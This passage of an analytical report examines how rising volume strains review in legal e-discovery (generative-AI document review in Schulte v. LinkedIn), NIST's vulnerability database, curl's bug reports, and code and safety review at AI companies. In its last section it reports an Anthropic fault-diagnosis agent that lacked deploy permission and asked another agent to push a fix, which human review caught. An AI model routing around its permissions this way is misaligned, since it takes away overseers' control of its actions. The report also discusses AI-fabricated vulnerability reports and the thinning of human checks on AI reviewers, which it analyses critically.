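MSL wanted to train the software and then review and produce only the 40,000 documents it ranked highest, at a cost of about $200,000. The plaintiffs objected to setting that limit before anyone knew which documents it would exclude, though they did not oppose the technology itself. Peck agreed with them and called the proposal a "pig in a poke." He said that if stopping at 40,000 would leave out many highly relevant documents, the review would have to continue past that number.

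He accepted most of the rest of MSL's plan. MSL would train the software in seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, with more rounds if its predictions had not stabilized, and would then read a random sample of the discarded documents. It also agreed to show the plaintiffs every nonprivileged document its lawyers had marked during training and in the final sample, including the irrelevant ones.

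The plaintiffs then complained that the plan did not specify how many relevant documents could turn up in that final sample before the review failed. Peck thought it was too early to decide. He reasoned that one highly damaging email might require MSL to retrain the software, while several that repeated known facts might not matter. His answer makes sense for a single case, but it leaves the acceptance threshold open until both sides know which one would suit them.

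Peck had recommended the technique in a trade magazine a few months before he approved the software. He gave five reasons for approving it: the parties had agreed to it, the collection was huge, the alternatives were worse, the cost had to be proportionate, and MSL's process was transparent. Only the claim that the alternatives were worse rested on research.

### How well people had been doing the job

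Many lawyers considered human reading the gold standard, but Peck called that a myth. The oldest study he cited, by David Blair and M. E. Maron in 1985, used 40,000 documents about an accident on the San Francisco area's rapid transit system. Experienced lawyers and paralegals had to retrieve at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each of 51 requests. They believed they had succeeded, but they had found only 20 percent on average. They searched with keywords and similar techniques, so the study doesn't show what share of the relevant documents people would find by reading every document.

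In a 2010 study by Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot, human reviewers agreed with one another about 70 to 75 percent of the time. Two computer systems agreed with an earlier human review at least as closely as a second human review did. But the earlier review must have contained mistakes, so a system that disagreed with it was sometimes right.

A 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack supported Peck's conclusion most directly. Using data from a research programme that tests search methods, they found that technology-assisted review could be more accurate than exhaustive manual review, even though it had people read only 1.9 percent of the documents on average. They also warned that not all technology-assisted reviews are equally good.

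Roitblat and colleagues attributed disagreements between reviewers to fatigue and differences in strategic judgement. Grossman and Cormack attributed only 5 percent of disagreements to borderline documents and most of the rest to human error. If Grossman and Cormack are right, most documents have a correct answer that a machine could find more reliably than a tired lawyer. If strategic judgement plays a larger part, two good lawyers could reasonably make different decisions about the same email, and measured recall would depend on whose decision counted as correct.

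### *Rio Tinto* and the rule against a higher standard

Three years later, two mining companies in a dispute agreed to use TAR. Peck (2015) approved their plan in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al* and called it "black letter law" that courts will permit the technology when the producing party wants it. Courts had refused when the requesting party tried to force it on an unwilling opponent. Peck quoted a 2014 Tax Court decision that compared choosing software to choosing between a paralegal and a senior lawyer, which judges do not normally do for a party. Under this approach, the producing party chooses who or what reviews its documents, and its opponent can complain about the result.

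Courts had not agreed on whether the opponent could see the documents that trained the software. Peck generally favoured cooperation, but he noted that the parties could instead check a review by estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in what one side had produced, and sampling the discarded documents. A few months later, in a second *Rio Tinto* order, he appointed Grossman as special master to handle disputes over the technology.

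He also wrote that it was inappropriate to hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review. If parties had to defend the software more thoroughly than older methods, he reasoned, arguing in court could cost more than the software saved. That is a good reason not to demand perfection. But parties rarely had to measure the recall of a manual review, so an equal standard could mean that nobody measures the software's recall either.

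### *Schulte v. LinkedIn* and generative AI

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a proposed class action, LinkedIn Premium subscribers allege that the company monopolized professional social networking and overcharged them. The parties' discovery protocol required each side to disclose any plan to use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out irrelevant documents. On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and said it would use Relativity aiR on the documents those searches found, which numbered 204,444.

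When the plaintiffs asked for details, LinkedIn said that it had used no training set, that the AI would make the final decisions on relevance, and that people would check samples from each category. The plaintiffs took three requests to Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who denied them all in an order entered on July 1. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons at length.

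| What the plaintiffs asked for | LinkedIn's position | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| No keyword filtering before the AI review | Filtering was proper under the protocol | Nobody had shown that the search strings were deficient, and courts had allowed such filtering before TAR |
| AI review of all the files of the 19 people whose documents LinkedIn was searching | The burden would be disproportionate | LinkedIn would have to process, host and review several terabytes |
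| Elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human checkers | The protocol did not require them | LinkedIn had disclosed its use of TAR, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific gap in what it produced |

The judge refused the request for accuracy figures because of a general rule against *discovery on discovery*, meaning requests for information about how an opponent searched rather than about the facts of the case. Courts usually allow such requests only if the requesting party can point to a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs pointed to the number of documents in the review, which she did not consider enough.

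She could apply these existing tests because she classed Relativity aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review." The protocol already covered such review, and earlier decisions had dealt with keyword filtering, so she needed no new rule for generative AI. According to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the protocol dated from 2023 and neither side had tried to amend it. The classification determined what LinkedIn had to disclose, but she did not find that a prompted language model is as accurate as software that lawyers have trained on examples.

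The judge did not decide whether AI should make the final decisions, because the plaintiffs never objected to that. Peck and Holz (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, call the order the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role. Peck, a retired judge, works at the law firm DLA Piper. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, more cautiously say the order neither endorsed the technology nor gave it extra scrutiny. The order does not bind other courts. ComplexDiscovery counted at least eight analyses by law firms and discovery companies within a month, and such firms often serve clients who want to use these tools.

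ComplexDiscovery reports that a British tribunal ruling in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms* in December 2025 accepted AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle the complexity of that case.

### What keyword filtering hides

The plaintiffs argued that the search strings would remove relevant documents before the AI could see them. In the earlier example, suppose that keyword searches had first reduced a collection of ten million documents to the million that the AI reviewed, and that 20,000 relevant documents were among those they removed. Over the whole collection,

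recall = 90,000 / (90,000 + 9,000 + 20,000) = 75.6%

The keyword search kept 83.2 percent of the relevant documents, and the AI found 90.9 percent of those, or 75.6 percent of all the relevant documents. Even a perfect AI reviewer could not have found more than 83.2 percent, because the search had already excluded the rest.

The usual accuracy figures would not reflect this loss. A sample of the AI's discards would still show 1 percent elusion, and a party could truthfully report 90.9 percent recall for the AI review. Even if the judge had granted the plaintiffs' request for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, those estimates might not have covered the documents that the search strings removed.

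Somebody would have to sample the documents that the keywords excluded, which is hard because relevant ones are so rare there. In the example, they make up about 1 in 450 of the nine million. A sample of 2,400 would contain about five, so the true number of lost documents could be anything from about 6,000 to 44,000, and overall recall would lie somewhere between 63 and 86 percent. Even this imprecise estimate would show that the filter had probably removed thousands of relevant documents, and it would cost far less than running the AI on everything. The *Schulte* plaintiffs asked the judge to ban the filter or bypass it, either of which would have been expensive. She ordered the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days, so the plaintiffs could still raise the issue there.

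### Access by agreement or by court order

Only the producing party holds the documents needed to measure elusion. After *Schulte*, an opponent who wants the elusion figures must first find a specific gap in the production, although those figures might be the best evidence of one. A plaintiff sometimes has other evidence, such as copies of emails that the company should have produced or a conversation with missing replies.

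In *"Search, Forward" with AI*, Favro quotes the full list of information the plaintiffs wanted. It included recall, precision and elusion with margins of error, how LinkedIn treated borderline documents, and how often its human checkers reversed a decision. The plaintiffs also asked whether the checkers could see the AI's prediction when they marked the sample, since that could bias them towards agreeing with it and make the AI look more accurate than it was.

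Six days after the *Schulte* order was entered, another magistrate judge in the same district approved an agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems* that gives the requesting party much of this. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) sets out the terms. A party that uses AI must disclose the model and its version, all prompts, and any later change to a prompt within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI excludes. ACEDS adds that if a party combines keyword filtering with AI review, its opponent can sample the removed documents.

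Unlike *Da Silva Moore*, the Cerebras agreement sets an acceptance threshold in advance, with the parties expecting elusion to stay at or below 3 percent. But elusion depends heavily on how common relevant documents are. In the million-document example, 3 percent elusion would mean 27,000 missed documents and recall of 76.9 percent. If only 20,000 of the million documents were relevant, a party could discard the entire collection and report elusion of 2 percent. A minimum for recall would be a more meaningful threshold, provided the parties also sampled the documents that keywords had removed.

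Courts can order some disclosure without an agreement. On July 2, a judge in the same district ordered Uber, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Uber*, to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the FTC had objected to the scope of what Uber was producing, and that the sample would show how Uber had trained its software.

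A generative AI review has no training documents to sample, so the prompt is the closest equivalent. Courts have not settled whether parties must reveal it. Lawyers' instructions to human reviewers are usually *work product*, which opponents generally cannot see, and Berman and colleagues advise clients to treat prompts the same way. But a prompt also determines which documents pass, so an opponent who cannot read it does not know what standard the documents had to meet.

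### Errors that recall does not show

Recall counts every relevant document equally, so it can stay high when the AI misses important documents. Suppose ten emails discuss a disputed deal under a code name that the prompt does not mention, and the AI discards all of them. In a review with 99,000 relevant documents, this lowers recall by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A random sample of 2,400 from the 900,000 discarded documents has less than a 3 percent chance of including any of the ten.

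Human reviewers might do better here even if they make more mistakes overall. If several people split the ten emails and had a 60 percent chance of recognizing each one, independently of the others, the chance of missing all ten would be about 1 in 10,000. The real chance could be higher, because reviewers who did not know the code name could all miss the same emails. But some of them might ask what the name meant, and the lawyers could then correct everyone's instructions. In an AI review, someone has to look for such misunderstandings deliberately, for example by searching the discarded documents for the names of the people most involved in the dispute.

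Language models can also give different answers when they review the same document twice, especially if the supplier has updated the model in between. A sample therefore measures the accuracy of only one run, and a later run could discard different documents even if its overall recall was similar. The Cerebras agreement partly addresses this by making parties disclose the model version and any change to the prompts. Keeping the original output also helps. A model's written reason for each decision gives lawyers more to inspect than the single mark a human reviewer typically leaves, although a plausible reason may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

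The flaws of manual review are a convincing reason not to ban AI review until it is perfect, but a much weaker reason not to measure it. Defenders of machine review can argue that manual review never had to meet a tougher test, even though its reviewers often disagreed and a tired lawyer could mark the same email differently on two days. But the studies behind Peck's 2012 ruling dated from 1985 to 2011, so they could not have tested today's language models. *Schulte* did not fill that gap because LinkedIn did not have to reveal its results.

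Machine review in *Schulte* therefore counts as a replacement for human reading under the definition used for code and peer review, though it could be better than what it replaced. A lawyer still has to sign the response and can face sanctions for certifying it improperly, so that part of the old standard survived. ComplexDiscovery suggests that the reasonable inquiry behind the signature will increasingly mean designing prompts, checking samples and keeping records of both. A lawyer who cannot explain those steps would have trouble defending the signature.

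Lower cost will encourage firms to adopt AI review whether or not such comparisons exist. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) reports that of the 23 respondents who priced both AI review and review by lawyers, 18 put AI review in a lower price band. The survey had only 47 responses and did not measure quality.

A direct comparison would be affordable in a large case. A human team and the AI could each review the same random sample of 2,400 documents. A senior lawyer could then settle their disagreements and spot-check their agreements without knowing which decisions were the AI's. If a tenth of the documents were relevant, the sample would contain about 240 relevant documents, enough to measure each method's recall to within about five percentage points. At the $5 per document that MSL estimated in 2012, the human review would cost $12,000. The parties could also measure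 what keyword filtering removed by drawing the sample before the filtering. If relevant documents were rarer, they would need a larger sample.

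## Vulnerability reports: official and open-source rule changes

On April 15, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stopped trying to analyse every publicly reported software vulnerability. NIST announced the change and gave the volume of reports as the reason, whereas the software company studied earlier let human review shrink for months before it changed any rule. Open-source developers face the same growth in reports at an earlier stage, when they must decide whether each report describes a real flaw and, if so, fix it.

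### What the database added

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. Most become public through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives each one a record with a unique number and a description. The non-profit MITRE runs the program for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Some software makers are *numbering authorities*, which issue records themselves, and anyone else can request a record through a public form.

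NIST's National Vulnerability Database copies each new record within about an hour. Its analysts then add details, a step called *enrichment*. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) lists four tasks: scoring the severity, naming the affected products and versions in a standard format, classifying the type of weakness, and collecting references. Security software uses the product names to find affected machines, and many organizations use the severity score to decide what to fix first. Analysts spend about 80 percent of their time on scoring and naming products. None of the four tasks requires them to reproduce the flaw.

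### The April change

NIST now prioritizes vulnerabilities that CISA knows attackers have exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical (NIST, 2026; Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

| | Old written rule | Rule from April 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New records | Analyse all of them | Analyse the priority categories and list the rest without analysis |
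| Severity | NIST scores every record | NIST routinely scores only records that arrive without a score |
| Records that change later | Analyse all of them again | Analyse again only if the change affects NIST's data |
| Unanalysed records from before March 1, 2026 | Clear the backlog | Mark them "Not Scheduled" |

NIST acknowledged that its categories could miss some serious vulnerabilities, and it lets users request an analysis by email.

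By NIST's count, submissions rose 263 percent from 2020 to 2025, and in early 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Its analysts enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any previous year, but they still couldn't keep up with the about 48,000 new records that appeared.

In practice, NIST had already moved away from the old rule on severity. In June 2025 it informally told analysts to stop scoring vulnerabilities that someone else had scored, though they sometimes still did. The inspector general thought the second scores were not worth the effort. Three specialists from the inspector general's office had scored 69 vulnerabilities, with two of them working independently on each, and the pairs gave the same score for only 8 (12 percent).

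That figure understates how consistent the scoring is. An answer has eight components, and all eight had to match. If two people agreed on each component 77 percent of the time, independently of the others, they would match on all eight only 12 percent of the time. The specialists were also not NIST's analysts, who train for several months and have their scores double-checked. The test does show that severity is partly a matter of judgement, which makes it more important who assigns the score. The submitter, who may have made the faulty product, now does this for most new records. NIST told the inspector general that submitters' scores could be biased but offered no evidence that they were.

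### How far volume explains the backlog

NIST's analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when the contract that employed them lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor would be ineligible for renewal, but did not sign a new contract until May 2024. The new team was not fully trained until November. CISA had meanwhile ended a contribution of nearly $3.8 million, about half of the database's funding in fiscal year 2023. At the start of June 2024 the backlog was about 13,000 records, almost half of the 27,000 it reached by the end of 2025.

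Some of the later growth was avoidable too. The inspector general estimated that a fully trained team working only on enrichment could process about 5,300 records a month. About 4,000 a month arrived in 2025, so such a team could have cut the backlog by about 15,000 over the year. But analysts had other duties, such as answering emails. NIST also waited until March 2025 to make full use of CISA's analyses of the same vulnerabilities, because its system could not show which agency had done the work. NIST objected that the evaluation was incomplete. CSO Online's *US government report slams NIST for NVD backlog* (2026) reports that NIST's defenders blame budget cuts.

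By spring 2026, however, even the full team would have fallen behind. Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, counted 13,441 new records from April 15 to June 15, or about 6,600 a month. Contracts and staffing explain much of the original backlog, but NIST could not return to analysing every record because there were too many new ones. NIST made its announcement after receiving a draft of the inspector general's report, which recommended less scoring, so the report may also have influenced the timing.

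AI's share of the growth is harder to establish because NIST's total does not separate AI from other causes. NIST's April notice did not mention AI, although SiliconANGLE (2026) called the technology a key driver. The inspector general expected more than 60,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly ten times as many as a decade earlier. Much of that decade passed before language models could find flaws in software. The number of records also grows when more organizations issue them. A project that becomes a numbering authority may publish records for minor flaws that it would once have fixed without publishing any, so the count can rise even if people find no more flaws.

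The evidence that AI is contributing to the increase is stronger in 2026. The spring pace was about 64 percent above the 2025 average. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, said in April that discovery tools based on language models were largely responsible for an increase in the product names his team had to handle. In August, NIST said AI-assisted discovery was adding to its analysts' work.

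### What users lost

Bos's figures show how far the new rule reduced coverage in its first two months.

| Records published April 15 to June 15, 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All, excluding rejected records | 13,441 | 100% |
| In a priority category | 8,342 | 62% |
| Analysed by NIST | 6,759 | 50% |
| Given product names by NIST | 6,755 | 50% |
| Given a severity score by NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

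The publisher of the analysis advertises a service to fill these gaps on the same page, so it has a reason to stress them. The median wait for analysis of priority records did fall, from more than ten days in January to less than two in June, though this excludes records that had not yet been analyzed.

The missing product names are probably the most serious loss. CISA stopped supplying them in December 2024, so NIST is the only federal source. A company that relies on them to search its systems may not learn that it runs a vulnerable program. Severity scores are easier to get elsewhere, but Bos points out that FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, tells providers to use NIST's score.

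Users had begun to look elsewhere before the April change. The inspector general surveyed cybersecurity professionals who had signed a 2024 open letter about the database. Of the respondents, 75 percent said they had relied on it less since the backlog began, but 80 percent agreed that it still offered data they could not get elsewhere. The respondents had already complained about the database, so other users may be more satisfied.

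The safety of the new triage depends on which vulnerabilities attackers use next. The list of exploited vulnerabilities cannot predict that, because a flaw is added only after an attack. The security company Truesec observed in August that reports of exploited vulnerabilities had not risen with the total, which suggests many of the additional records describe flaws of little use to attackers. NIST could test its categories by counting how many unscheduled records are later added to the exploited list. It would also need to analyse those records quickly. From February 2024 to December 2025, its analysts took longer than one weekday on 34 percent of the newly exploited vulnerabilities the inspector general examined.

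NIST is now trying to automate part of the work. In *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, it announced an AI tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment, and in *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), it promised early results from an AI agent already in use at the database. NIST also asked the public 30 questions about modernizing the database, with answers due by October 13. One issue, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*, is which tasks should stay under human review.

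Product names would be a good place to start testing such tools, because a version of a program either contains the flaw or doesn't. NIST could run a tool on records its analysts have already completed and have a second person settle any disagreements between the tool and the analysts. Severity would be a harder test. The inspector general also tried an AI model on the scoring exercise, and its scores were about as inconsistent as the human specialists'.

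### Fabricated records

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability descriptions, many of them for SQLite, a widely used database program. Several became official records, some with severity scores as high as 9.8 out of 10. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company JFrog judged 54 of the 55 to be invented.

JFrog examined six of the SQLite records in detail. The researchers read the source code of the named versions, built them in isolation, and ran the supplied attack code with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. One record placed the flaw at line 3555 of a file that has 2,706 lines. According to another, a later version had fixed the flaw, but the file in question had not changed between the two versions. JFrog also ran the texts through an AI detector, which flagged them, but the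 mismatches with the code are much stronger evidence that the flaws were invented.

Berger argues that NIST was a safety net against such records until its analysis broke down in 2024. The details of the case only partly support this. Some of the fake records already had severity scores and product names, so they had been enriched to some extent without anyone noticing that the flaws didn't exist. The analysts' work might not have exposed them in earlier years either, because a severity score describes how bad a flaw would be if the report were true.

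People downstream had to do the checking. On July 28, a commenter on Nair's (2026) entry in Red Hat's bug tracker called two of the records "completely bogus." MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis, according to Coopersmith's (2026) *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. The false records were therefore official for only a few days, but many organizations automatically create repair jobs for critical vulnerabilities. Berger warns that an AI agent given such a job might change working code to fix a nonexistent flaw.

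Reproducing every reported flaw would take far more work than enrichment, but software could have caught three of the six with a quick check that the named function and line exist in the named version, much as ICLR's software looked up references. This check would miss fabrications that cite real code, so a person would still have to run the attack whenever the cited code exists.

### curl and the end of its bounty

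curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, servers and other devices. From 2019 the project ran a *bug bounty*, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In *The pressure* (2026) and earlier posts on the same blog, lead developer Daniel Stenberg says that the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000.

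More than 15 percent of the vulnerability reports submitted to curl used to describe real vulnerabilities. From 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, as people submitted AI-written reports without checking them. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report that included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session. The session was fake, and the function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist in curl.

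Stenberg first tried less drastic remedies. A form required people to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Public ridicule helped a little. He decided against charging a fee because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings would be kept out. On January 31, 2026, the project stopped paying rewards. Its security team still had to confirm a flaw before publishing it, so the project did not start accepting weaker reports.

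It is unclear how much ending the bounty helped. In early February Stenberg thought it might make little difference. By his next announcement, reports had fallen substantially, but the project had also moved its reporting from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, so some senders may not have known where to send them. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

Bounties alone can't explain why curl received so many bad reports. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had received about as many reports as before or slightly fewer over the previous year. A developer in the audience at Stenberg's February talk said their project had seen a 600 percent increase without ever offering a bounty.

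### When the reports became good

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that the bad reports had been practically gone since spring 2026, although every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI in some way. These reports were wordy but typically accurate, and often included a working demonstration of the problem. More than one arrived per day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. Halfway through one release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project.

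This made the work harder. The team can close a false report once it has shown that the claim is wrong, though that sometimes takes a long time. If the report is real, the team must also judge its severity, write a fix, find out which versions are affected, publish an explanation and keep the reporter informed. As an invented example, suppose a false report takes 2 hours and a real one takes 12. If 4 of 100 reports are real, the team needs 240 hours. If 30 are real, it needs 500. In Naito's formula, the reviewer time per item (L) has risen from 2.4 to 5 hours because the reports improved. If the number of reports also doubles, the total reaches 1,000 hours. The load rises with the share of real reports whenever a real report takes longer to handle than a false one.

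Most of the usual responses to overload work less well when the reports are valid. Conferences can cap the number of papers per author, and a good paper they turn away can go elsewhere, but if curl turns away a report of a real vulnerability, its users keep running software with a known hole. A growing queue leaves such holes open for longer, and other people with similar AI tools may find them in the meantime. Dropping the reward can discourage people who invent flaws, but it also removes a reason for skilled people to look for real ones.

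Triage by severity seems more promising, because curl has had only low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities since its last high-severity one in October 2023. But somebody has to examine a report before they know it is minor. Stenberg says AI tools, like human reporters, are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug and at judging severity.

In May 2026, a scan of curl by Anthropic's model Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team concluded that three were false alarms about documented behaviour, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real, low-severity vulnerability. The scan was useful, but accepting its verdicts would have meant publishing four mistaken records. One scan of an unusually well-tested program is weak evidence of how often such tools are wrong elsewhere, and newer models may do better.

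The curl team has so far kept its standard by working more. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week, and he wrote in *The pressure* that he now spent almost all his time on security reports. He added that his wife had raised concerns about his hours and that he might soon have to cut them. He wants companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers but does not expect much to change.

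The load could also ease if there are fewer flaws left to find. Over the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, other AI tools led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl. But better tools may find flaws that earlier ones missed, and new code brings new flaws. If the number of remaining flaws is shrinking, the project should eventually receive fewer reports of real flaws in its older code, even as the tools improve.

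## Safety auditing inside AI companies

AI companies have many more engineers than curl does, but their own models now write most of their code, and at least one company no longer has people review all of it. These companies need to check the code and experiments used to build a model, because a mistake or malicious change there could carry over into the finished product. They also need to check the argument that the finished model is safe to use. Growing volume has clearly changed code review at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its safety arguments have also become harder to support, but mainly because its models are now too capable for the existing tests.

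### How Anthropic reviews its code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure doesn't measure how much of the code anyone reads. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but more lines still take longer to review. If an engineer spent five hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading eight times as much equally closely would take forty hours.

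Anthropic's description of its code review rules has changed. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the chance that its models contribute to a catastrophe, lists human code review as a safeguard. People reviewed code before it entered shared codebases, which held some research code and most of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models. In a later account, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, the company's deputy security chief, Clinton, writes that Anthropic now reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code" and that AI agents review the rest. Clinton attributes the change to volume, because once most developers were running several agents at a time, the team could only move as fast as people could read.

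Human review therefore now covers less of the code, but it is unclear how much less. Clinton says that some entire codebases still require strict human approval, but does not say what share of the code they make up or whether they include the code that trains new models. If they do, the safeguard in the February report may still be in place for the code where it matters most.

Several agents now examine each pull request, each for a narrow class of problem. An agent must write a proof that a finding is valid before posting it. The company logs every automated approval with the reasoning behind it, and people read a sample of these approvals, weighted towards riskier code. Clinton doesn't give the size of the sample or how often people overturn the agents' approvals, so it is unclear how much human checking remains or how well the agents perform.

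The share of pull requests that receive substantive review comments has grown from 16 to 54 percent, mostly because the company came to trust the agents' findings. This share does not measure how many comments were right or how many faults drew no comment. It could also rise if the code got worse, since reviewers would have more to object to. People could be commenting less even as the share rises, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

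Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. Those bugs had got past the checks of the time, so this is evidence that the AI finds faults that people miss. But the test leaves out the bugs that people caught. Suppose human reviewers caught 80 of every 100 bugs and the AI catches a third of the other 20, or about 7. To match the human total, it would also have to catch about 73 of the 80, or 92 percent. If people had caught only 50 of the 100, it would have to catch about 67 percent of those. The best agent in Yang and colleagues' test found 80 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, which would be enough in the second case but not in the first.

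The bugs that cause incidents on a chatbot site may also differ from those that matter most for safety. A bug in the code that trains a model might cause no outage and so not show up in a retrospective study.

Anthropic already runs tests that could provide better evidence. New AI reviewers start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, in which people must approve their comments, and staff try to insert malicious changes to see whether the reviewers detect them. This resembles the audit with planted errors that Naito proposes. The detection rate would be more informative than any of the figures above, but Clinton does not report it. Clinton also claims that separate review agents don't share biases and blind spots, which is doubtful if they run on the same model, given how much AI reviewers overlap in experiments.

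An incident at Anthropic suggests why the remaining human checks matter. The company has an agent that diagnoses faults in its live systems but has no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, this agent messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push a fix. Human review caught the attempt. Clinton concludes that companies must consider which other agents an agent can reach when they assess what it can do.

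AI has also taken over part of an earlier check, the security review of a project's design. Claude compares the design with a catalogue of known attack techniques, and a team may approve its own launch if Claude rates the risk low enough. Anthropic allowed this once it was confident in Claude's ratings. Because the approval then comes from people who want to launch, the check depends almost entirely on the accuracy of Claude's rating, and Clinton gives no error rate for it.

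### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Google have also said that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Like Anthropic's 80 percent, these figures describe how much code AI writes, not how much of it is reviewed. OpenAI has published data on its researchers' productivity, the speed of their experiments, and how often they have to intervene in an agent's work. A falling intervention rate could mean that agents need less help, or that people are no longer looking closely enough to notice when help is needed.

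Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models do. A colleague who posts as roon said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but now had to ask another copy of the model to read it. These two accounts don't establish what happens across the company, and neither describes its formal rules.

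Anthropic's figures for August 2026 suggest that such habits could be common there too. Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development, meaning it completed most of each task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that someone can give that approval without understanding the work.

### The February 2026 safety argument

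To argue that a finished model is safe, a company needs evidence about the model itself. One danger Anthropic considers is that AI could automate AI research, which might speed up progress too much for anyone to manage the risks. In February 2026, the company rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, by comparing the model with an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

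| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public benchmark | Solved 21 of 45 on average |
| Internal research tasks, first set | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal research tasks, second set | Scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Anthropic reported that none thought the model met the threshold |
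| Rate of improvement from model to model | Roughly steady, with low confidence |

The two sets of research tasks were the closest to the work in question, but they could no longer rule out the danger because the first was saturated and Opus 4.6 had passed the limit on the second. Anthropic did not conclude that the model matched a junior researcher. It relied mainly on staff who said that the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities.

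That judgement may well have been correct. The 0.6 limit reflected the opinion of the person who designed the tasks, and a model can do well on tidy exercises without being able to do a job. But the standard had changed from a numerical test to the opinion of the company's employees, so a model that could no longer pass the test could still be approved.

### METR's review

METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do unaided, examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Most of its objections concerned the survey.

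The survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. A respondent who put the chance at 45 percent therefore had to give the same answer as one who put it at 1 percent, and the risk could have been large even if every respondent had answered "unlikely".

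The survey's wording may have encouraged that answer. Staff read in the introduction that their responses were one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and they saw a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge such questions well, because it had found in its own experiments that developers are poor at estimating AI's effect on their work. Staff estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 percent.

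Five of the 16 did not choose "unlikely" at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed them hard, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

Following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey even without pressure. Suppose 4 of the 16 respondents thought the model might meet the threshold, and a quarter of each group misread the question and gave the opposite answer. Then 3 of the 4 would give a worrying answer, and so would 3 of the other 12. Talking to those six people would correct the 3 false alarms. Nobody would talk to the worried person who had given a reassuring answer by mistake, so the final count would be 3 instead of 4.

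METR also objected to the reasoning that connected the survey to the conclusion. It argued that ruling out full automation was not enough, because research could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. Most of the reassuring evidence therefore arrived after the release, when a safety argument is less useful.

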